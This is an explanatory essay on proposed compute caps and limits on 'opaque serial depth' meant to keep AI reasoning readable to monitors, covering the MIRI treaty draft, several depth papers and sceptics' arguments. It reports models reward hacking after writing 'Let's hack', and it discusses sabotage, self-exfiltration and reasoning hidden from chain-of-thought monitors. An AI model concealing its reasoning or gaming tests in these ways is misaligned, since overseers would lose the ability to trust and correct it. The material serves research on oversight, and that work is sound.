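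MIRI therefore calls its thresholds a gamble. The first bet is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods that someone later develops illegally. The second figure has to be lower because inspectors could reject unapproved methods in the runs they monitor, but nobody would check the smaller runs.

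The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It also expects any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time better methods would get more out of the same compute. A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than 1,000, but the team gave this little weight. It did set the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

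The fog argument supports a low threshold, but it doesn't favour 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. MIRI says it isn't committed to its exact figures and that setting the threshold too low would waste a huge amount of value.

A training run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute allowed under the ceiling, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about twenty times. People could still use models like these, because the agreement restricts new training.

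Governments have so far used compute thresholds mainly to impose duties on developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same figure to decide which developers must publish safety information. A company can legally exceed any of these thresholds if it meets the requirements, whereas MIRI's ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

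Advocates of bans disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Part of this thousandfold gap exists because the caps serve different purposes. Aguirre's allows very capable models and relies on liability and licensing to manage them, while MIRI's is meant to keep new models below the current frontier.

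### Keeping a cap effective

Advocates of a cap accept that a fixed limit would become less effective as methods improve. In 2023 Aguirre warned that if the computation needed to train the most capable systems fell as quickly as it had for image-recognition models, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The proposals try to address this by lowering the cap, slowing the improvement in methods and monitoring the chips.

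Miotti would have states meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency's director-general could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of a fifteen-country council approved it. The agency could also test models that developers had trained legally, to see whether the limits were still low enough.

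Repeatedly lowering the limits would make them cover more and more ordinary work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that models well below current thresholds can already be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt much harmless academic and business use. It concludes that regulators will eventually have to add tests of what models can do. Faster hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre calculated in 2023 that a high-end consumer graphics card might reach 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the speed limit in his example, within about a decade.

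The MIRI plan would therefore restrict research too. The If Anyone Builds It draft covers work that makes models more capable or cheaper to train, methods that spread training across scattered or consumer machines, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The agency would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. To check compliance, it could interview people who used to do such research, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

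These restrictions are essential to the plan because the hardware rules leave a gap. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI considers long enough that someone might notice. The same chips would reach the 10²³ limit on post-training in 73 days and the 10²² reporting threshold in about a week. MIRI admits that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, so much of what happens below the ceiling would depend on whether researchers obey the law.

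Larger clusters would face much closer monitoring. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit a chip's speed, its memory bandwidth or its links, so that a site could run models but not train large ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

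Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site within 24 hours. Before leaving the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, including in countries that never signed.

### Whether the tools exist

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI (2025), lists 35 measures that a halt might need and grades how ready the technology for each one is. It rates 15 measures high, 12 medium and 8 low, where high means that no technical obstacle remains. The measures rated high are mostly familiar ones, such as tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, spying and protecting whistleblowers. Chips that report their own location or enforce rules on their use are rated low, which means that they do not even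 have working prototypes.

Aguirre is more optimistic. He says that current chips already contain what a first version of his scheme needs, and points out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely. But locking a thief out of a phone is easier than stopping a government that owns the chips and has years to take them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports Barnett on this point, finding that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those available now are of limited use for verification.

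Barnett and colleagues suggest avoiding some of the difficulty by stopping production of new AI chips. Chip factories are large, fragile and very expensive, so rival states could easily check that they were idle without working out what anyone's chips were computing. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or research, if governments acted early enough. They cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the plan gets weaker the longer governments wait.

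In 2025 MIRI's team acknowledged that the political will for its agreement did not exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), based on the same plan, has the more modest aim of identifying what governments would have to do now to be able to impose such limits later, if they came to believe further development was too dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends against waiting, because the evidence may not get much clearer before it is too late.

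### What restraint buys and what it costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines the case for restraint in a series of essays on making advanced AI safe. He supports serious efforts to slow development when safety requires it. Slowing down would give more time, mainly for research on how to make AI systems safe.

He doubts that countries are bound to race. Suppose two rivals each believe that the risk of human extinction is 50% if their own side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, racing would raise its own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and it may well decide that winning isn't worth that. Restraint can therefore be stable if each side trusts the other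 to keep to it, which is why inspection matters so much. The reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the risk.

Delay does harm even when everyone cooperates. People go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and civilisation remains exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year from such causes, and that the other dangers carry about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. On these rough figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delay would easily meet that standard for a few years of research, though perhaps not for decades.

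His main doubt about whether a cap would work is that methods keep improving. If they kept improving at recent rates during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up with the leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or AI systems might speed it up. A research group is also much harder to detect than a data centre, and the surveillance needed to be sure that no such group existed anywhere would itself be frightening.

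Ending a pause safely would also be hard, because whoever decides that a new system is safe enough to build needs to see how it works. A national regulator can keep a company's secrets, but an international body with staff from both the United States and China would find this far harder, and leaks could help the secret projects that the agreement was meant to prevent. If countries solved this by merging their AI projects, or by letting one dominant power enforce the rules, they would concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his central worries. He also takes seriously the possibility that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states, and that an overhang would build up while the limits lasted.

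Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could use limits on compute to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. Whether that is enough depends on what people do with the time. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the safety research, which could be fast but would require the agreement to leave them enough computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book that the draft treaty accompanies, think the problem is too hard for people of today's intelligence and would first enhance the human mind. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing that to take more than a decade, and he is much less confident that a cap would hold that long.

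## The case for keeping unreadable serial computation short

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the safety research during a pause, which is only sensible if people can check how those systems reach their results. One way to check is to read what a model writes while it works through a problem. To keep this reasoning readable, some researchers would limit how much serial computation a model can do between pieces of text. Developers could still use as many chips as they wanted, and a model could reason for days, provided the reasoning went through readable text. Any loss of speed or ability would be a side effect.

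### Why long reasoning has to appear in text

The argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It starts from how information moves through a transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's leading language models.

Within a forward pass, information moves up from each layer to the next. It also moves from earlier tokens to later ones, because each layer can read stored results for the text so far. But it can't move back down. In a model with 80 layers, layer 61 can use a result from layer 60, for the same token or a later one, but layer 10 can use that result only if the model writes it as a token, which enters at the first layer on the next pass.

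A model must write out part of any chain of reasoning that has more dependent steps than its layers can perform, however long the prompt is. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory. Most people can multiply 12 by 15 in their heads, but they need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and somebody else can read what they write.

The architecture guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the tokens, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues attribute readability to training. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it tends to use words roughly as people do. The researchers believe this is true of current models but may not last. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, whatever the reasoning looks like, and much more of this training could make the text drift away from ordinary language.

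The argument also depends on dangerous behaviour requiring long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for sabotage, or for a model copying itself out of its developer's control, since both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Redwood Research, adds that a model could consider many strategies in parallel but might still have to develop and revise one of them step by step. Other harmful acts need little thought, and there will be more of these as people trust AI systems with more important tasks.

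Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and automated monitors that read the chain of thought have caught misbehaviour this way. Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how much of this success comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much comes from habit. The distinction matters because a limit on depth preserves only the need, and a change in training could remove the habit without changing the architecture.

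Even so, the idea has some industry support. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises its members to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else being equal, until other ways of looking inside models give as much insight.

### Measuring the longest unreadable chain

Turning this preference into a limit requires a way to measure depth. Counting layers, the obvious method, is imprecise because designers disagree about what a layer is, and one layer can do much more than another. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

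They treat a model as a circuit, in which numbers travel along wires between gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same thing, so a model's depth is that of the shallowest one with a reasonable number of gates (at most polynomial in the number of parameters). Without this limit on gates, any model would look shallow, because a gigantic table could list the answer to every possible input.

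They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch between readable points:

opaque serial depth = the largest value, over all readable points, of the depth needed to compute that point from earlier readable points

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the serial steps in the model as its designers built it.

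Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth is the sum of three parts:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a parameter and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by parameters at the same time (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
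- The output multiplies four numbers (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, just as a knockout tournament takes two rounds for four players and ten for a thousand. This is why making a model wider adds so little depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 3, a family of models whose parameters Google lets anyone download. The smallest has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of those layers the model looks back over only 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. In the other four it looks back over the whole text, which can be 32,768 tokens long, and each has a depth of 181. Another 48 steps turn the tokens into numbers at the start and the numbers into a choice of token at the end:

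22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length also has little effect on depth, since doubling the maximum length adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

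These calculations took hours for each model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does them in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but the evidence is thin. The only mixture-of-experts model they tested had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had 28 layers instead of 48. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in the later Gemma 4 family, where a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters had a depth of 21,235 and an ordinary model with 31 billion had a depth of 13,750.

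### How depth grows in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in designs that pass more than text from one step to the next. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the model's width (how many internal numbers it holds for each token). The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
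| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a running internal state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the last layer's output back into the first layer | L × (number of latent steps) × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that stores internal numbers | No fixed limit |

In an ordinary transformer, doubling the length of the text adds only a step or two per layer to the longest path of serial computation. In a recurrent network, that path can run along the whole text as well as up the layers, so a text of 100,000 tokens adds 100,000 stages. Latent reasoning is deeper still, because each latent step adds a whole forward pass. With unreadable memory, the path has no fixed limit, because a model can read a stored result, do more work on it and store it again each time it runs.

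These results are the main reason to limit depth in particular. An architecture could do thousands of times more unreadable serial computation than today's models with the same number of parameters, the same chips and the same total amount of computation, so a compute cap would not prevent it.

### A second definition

Sheffield and colleagues keep the basic idea but are stricter about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or another model standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from the contents of that point alone. The other is to look at whether training shaped the point to imitate human writing, with little pressure in other directions. Sheffield and colleagues build on the second. They count a point as readable only if it meets these conditions:

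- The model learned in its initial training to produce material there that people can understand. Code and images count as well as text.
- Developers haven't since added new types of output, such as raw internal numbers or invented tokens with no human meaning.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data.
- The training software doesn't adjust the model by tracing errors back through the tokens, as it does through the layers.

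A chain of thought can meet all of these conditions and still be gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because the conditions let a developer calculate the depth before training, from the design and training plan alone. MIRI chose to count FLOP for much the same reason.

They also apply the measure to whole AI systems. An agent that saves notes in ordinary text, or a group of agents that send each other written messages, has the same depth as a single forward pass. If the notes or messages consisted of the model's internal numbers, the chain of unreadable computation would continue through them.

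For an ordinary transformer, they give this approximation, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the model's width and S is the length of the text in tokens. Nearly all the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer has four sums of about d numbers and one of S numbers. The 17 is made up of 7 steps for a shorter sum of about 128 numbers, 2 extra steps because one part of the layer is four times as wide as the rest, and 8 steps for various small operations.

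For example, take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the width would add 240 steps, or less than 5%, and doubling the text length would add 60. Running all the layers twice before each token, as a looped transformer can, would double the depth to 10,320. A thousand latent steps would multiply the original depth by a thousand, to 5.16 million. In theory, loops can replace a good deal of written reasoning, since Saunshi et al. (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that T loops can simulate T steps of a chain of thought.

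The two papers use different gates, so their depths can't be compared. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do the work of several simpler ones. Counted this way, the small network's depth falls from 9 to 1, because it turns a single number into another. They calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. A legal limit of, say, 10,000 steps would therefore be meaningless unless the law also defined a step. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a published model's, calculated in the same way. OpenAI had already made a looser comparison of this kind, between GPT-6 Astra and its own GPT-4.

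### One model with two depths

Which points count as readable can matter far more than which gates are chosen. DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing its answer from left to right. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens the model rates as likely.

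Engels and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, calculated DiffusionGemma's depth under both assumptions. If the blends are unreadable, the longest chain runs through all 48 rounds and has 608,016 steps, 28.6 times as many as in the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If the blends are readable, the longest chain has 23,571 steps, 1.1 times as many as in the Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the 608,016 steps to about a third.

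To find out which figure was fairer, they removed every token with a probability below 3% from each blend. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In 800 sample conversations, more than 85% of the remaining tokens, even in the earliest rounds, matched the final token at that position or one nearby, or were close to one in meaning. The blends seem to contain mostly guesses about the wording.

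Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as deep, because the model did not learn the blends from human writing. They think this sort of analysis is worthwhile but expect it to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues admit that their own argument "is not airtight" and that different training might have made the blends harder to read. The stricter rule is safer and easier for a regulator to apply, but it would penalise a developer who had made an unusual design understandable.

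### Depth in open-weight models

A limit is easier to accept if it doesn't interfere with what developers already want to do. Sheffield and colleagues calculated the depth of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that it closely followed the number of layers and had grown slowly in recent years. None of the open-weight models that reason in text had a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

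They found that depth grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. A model that uses 16 times as many is therefore only about twice as deep. They combined this with two other trends to estimate how fast depth will grow:

1. The usual advice for efficient training is to increase parameters with the square root of training compute, so depth should grow with its eighth root.
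2. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and the eighth root of 5 is about 1.22.

If depth grew 22% a year, it would double every three to four years. They concede that developers may find it best to increase depth somewhat faster.

On these figures, a ceiling at twice today's depth would leave room for several years of ordinary growth and would immediately rule out latent reasoning over hundreds of steps. MIRI's cap on training compute, by contrast, would stop developers from repeating training runs they have already done. A depth limit would hold developers back later, if latent reasoning turned out to be cheaper or better than written reasoning. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable designs, but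 each would worry about being outcompeted by one that didn't. How strong an agreement they would need depends on the "monitorability tax", which is how much developers give up by keeping their designs readable.

Checking compliance would also be harder than with a compute cap, because inspectors would have to see a model's code to calculate its depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is more modest, calling on companies to openly share evidence of how their architectures and training methods affect monitoring.

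### Text that doesn't show the reasoning

Low depth forces some reasoning into text, but the text may be incomplete or misleading. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones happen inside the model. Training can also make the text harder to follow without changing the depth, so two models with the same design would get the same depth figure even if one wrote clear, honest reasoning and the other wrote garbled reasoning.

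Even accurate text may not explain how a model got its answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After four rounds its answer was 9. It then filled in the reasoning further down the block and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Anyone can read each version of the block, but the finished text puts the answer before the reasoning that led to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that ordinary language models mostly avoid it because they write in order and imitate the way people explain things.

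The usual reply is to measure readability separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score a chain of thought for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Other tests change something in a model's prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the text what influenced the answer. Engels and colleagues ran such tests on DiffusionGemma and found it about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. However, its answers filled many blocks, and it works like an ordinary model from one block to the next, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a block.

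Even if such tests measure what people care about, one reason to limit depth as well is that the tests come after training, when a developer has already spent the money and has a strong incentive to release the model. A commenter on the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a common nickname for reasoning in internal numbers) gives another reason, arguing that tests alone will make models look safer than they are. The commenter suggests that developers make commitments about both architecture and test results. Sheffield and colleagues also present depth as a complement to direct tests.

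### A long chain that does very little

Depth can also be misleadingly high. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was much deeper than similar models. In each of its 61 layers, it twice runs a procedure that rescales a small table of numbers over and over until the rows and columns balance. Each run adds about 100 steps:

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call it a flaw that their definition counts this procedure. But the procedure may not explain all of the high figure. When they ignored it, the longest remaining path was only 25% shorter, which suggests that the model has other long paths too.

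They offer a few remedies. A company could ask for an exemption by showing that a long calculation uses few operations and no learned parameters, which would reveal little about its design. Gates that each handle 256 bits instead of 32 would reduce each run of the procedure to a single step, though the definition would need other changes to prevent abuse. A measure that gives less weight to steps that do little work would be better still, but nobody has worked one out.

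Kimi K3, another open-weight model, is a harder case because some of its layers use a partly recurrent method, which gives it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a real concern, but less serious than the same depth in ordinary layers. Granting exemptions would therefore require judgement, and companies would have a reason to argue for them. But errors in those judgements would be small compared with the hundredfold or thousandfold increases that latent reasoning could bring.

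The measure also has a gap in the other direction. If a developer's deep recurrent models switched from sending each other written messages to exchanging internal numbers, much more work would become unreadable, but the depth might hardly change. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the largest number of FLOP that any group of models performs without readable text in between.

### How low a limit would have to be

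Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026), objects that current depths are already too great for a limit to provide much assurance. He had asked experts on circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of limited size and depth can compute, about arguments of this kind, and their shared view so far was that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. If a model can do hundreds of steps between tokens, Irving says, "this is a fake bound". He compares it to announcing that someone monitors the chain of thought without saying how often the monitor is wrong.

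Every model in this section has a depth in the thousands, so all of them would fail Irving's test if it were taken literally. Arike assumes that Irving means hundreds of layers, since existing models have long exceeded a hundred serial operations. Under that reading, today's open-weight models would pass, but a design with many loops would not. The test would also be much stricter than an earlier proposal by Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which would still count a model as relying mainly on text if it did up to 100,000 serial operations between readable tokens. By Roger's count, GPT-3 does about 400 in a forward pass, so his limit would allow about 250 loops.

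Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical results that support Irving. These show that, if certain widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems. But the results describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger, and don't identify any dangerous task that needs more than 5,160 steps, or more than 50,000.

Defenders of the measure can reply that they never claimed it proves safety. Sheffield and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy, useful mainly for distinguishing today's designs from ones that would hide far more reasoning. The evidence that today's depths are low enough comes from experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests on problems that models could solve only with a chain of thought, in which the models struggled to evade a monitor and still solve the problem. Arike finds Irving's general point plausible but is reassured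 when a new model is about as deep as its predecessors.

This reply justifies a limit near current depths only as long as the experiments keep giving the same result. Engels and colleagues cite findings that newer models can connect more facts in a single forward pass than older ones. Researchers have also trained models to compress several written steps into one pass. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this does not change the depth, so a model could stay within a fixed limit while writing down less and less of its reasoning.

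## The case that such limits are misplaced or will not last

Sceptics argue that better methods make any fixed limit less effective over time, and they doubt that anyone could pick a safe number. Some also think a limit could make matters worse, either by excluding the wrong systems or by leading to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

### Human intelligence on 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while NVIDIA rates its H100 GPU at up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Human-level intelligence is evidently possible on very little power, so a small machine is not necessarily safe.

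Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate how many operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relies on most starts from synapses, the connections through which brain cells signal to each other:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

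He also scaled up from computer models of parts of the visual system, and calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is enough arithmetic to match a human brain on Carlsmith's central estimate. His estimates range from a hundredth of an H100 to 100 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

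Carlsmith himself points out most of the comparison's limits. It assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create. It also assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, which the H100 in the earlier example lacked when writing a single stream of text. One researcher who simulated a brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated them at every step. Running a system also takes far less computation than training it. One image-recognition model needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train.

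These figures are not minimums either, because the most efficient way to do the brain's work may not resemble the brain. They are a good reason to distrust any claim that no system under a given limit could think as well as a person, but they don't show that anyone knows how to build such a system.

### A gaming PC, or a chip from 1982

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects AGI to need less hardware than Carlsmith's central estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% probability that an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann could run at human speed on one high-end gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He assumed that researchers would already have had about three years to make the method more efficient.

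His calculation starts from Carlsmith's but uses the lower synapse count and one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks the true requirement could be much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers could run the brain's methods directly instead of simulating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3,000 MHz PC, but cruder imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz machines. The analogy makes a large reduction plausible, though Byrnes admits he has no justification for the factor of 100 in particular.

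Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further. In a discussion Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. He doubts the first because a 286 can use only 16 MB of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold enough knowledge of the world. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes a related assumption about how far the brain falls short of the efficiency that physics allows. What might be possible after centuries of work also has little bearing on a limit meant to last ten years.

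The best objections to Byrnes's estimate concern memory. He first put the brain's stored knowledge at no more than about 10 GB. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the figure to 100 GB but didn't change his probabilities. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 1,000 GB/s, so it could read 10 GB a hundred times a second. 100 GB wouldn't fit, and even if it did, the card could read it only ten times a second. Byrnes replies that most of a person's memories are inactive at any moment, so the chip wouldn't have to read them all.

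Two commenters on Byrnes's essay think much larger machines would be needed. One argues that, because of memory bandwidth, the work would need about 100 RTX 4090s. The other, an engineer who works on AI chips, allows one byte for each of the brain's synapses. That comes to 68 terabytes, which he would spread over 960 of NVIDIA's A100 chips in a machine costing perhaps $50 million. They disagree with Byrnes about whether a computer has to store something for every synapse. Byrnes thinks the brain needs many synapses per fact only because it stores and calculates in the same place, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

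| Estimate or limit | FLOP/s | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound for AGI | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 |
| Carlsmith, top of his main range | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance that more is required | 10²¹ | 1 million |

MIRI's limit would cover the machine if the engineer is right, but if Byrnes is right, no inspector could find it among all the gaming PCs.

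Training might not be out of reach either. Byrnes notes that a person becomes a competent engineer in about 20 years. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that much thinking comes to:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This sum is below the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. It leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain, though Byrnes suspects a small team could work that out by trial and error. Nobody has yet found a way to train an AI this efficiently.

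Supporters of limits can reply that a limit set above the theoretical minimum could still be useful, because the first AGI will probably be inefficient and may need one of the world's largest clusters, even if a later version needs only hardware that fits on a desk. Byrnes answers that a new approach could just as well come from a start-up or a university group, which would develop it on whatever hardware it had. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes an extreme version of this, in which a small team's program goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less, on very little hardware. The most capable language models so far have come from large clusters, which is some evidence for the supporters' view, but language models are only one approach to AI.

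Another reply is that large machines will always run smarter AIs than small ones, so responsible developers would keep their advantage. Byrnes doubts that they would use this advantage to protect everyone else. He points out that governments, despite their power, have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. An AI that could design a pandemic would be dangerous even if a smarter one existed elsewhere.

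MIRI responded to the uncertainty by setting the limit low. That makes sense if the purpose is to gain time, but Byrnes's argument is a serious problem for anyone who expects a limit on large clusters to prevent AGI permanently.

### A limit that excludes only the better kind

Cogliati (2026), in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, argues that a low limit can be more dangerous than a higher one. The argument has four steps:

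1. Any AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware.
2. An ethical AGI, one that can correctly choose actions that don't harm others, also has a minimum.
3. The ethical minimum is probably higher. Starting from the smallest ethical AGI, a programmer could delete the parts that work out which resources other beings are using, and the result would be a smaller AGI that simply takes what it can.
4. If a limit falls between the two minimums, and everyone obeys it, any AGI that anyone builds will be unethical.

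The fourth step follows from the others. The third is less certain, and Cogliati acknowledges that the minimums might be the same if AGIs work out ethics for themselves or if ethics is easy to add.

Even if there is a gap, it could be very narrow. An AGI that wants to take things from people also has to understand them, so it would need much of the same knowledge as an ethical one. The main difference might be in what it wants, which needn't require much hardware. If ethics required 1% more hardware, a limit would fall in the gap only by very bad luck, since Carlsmith's main estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

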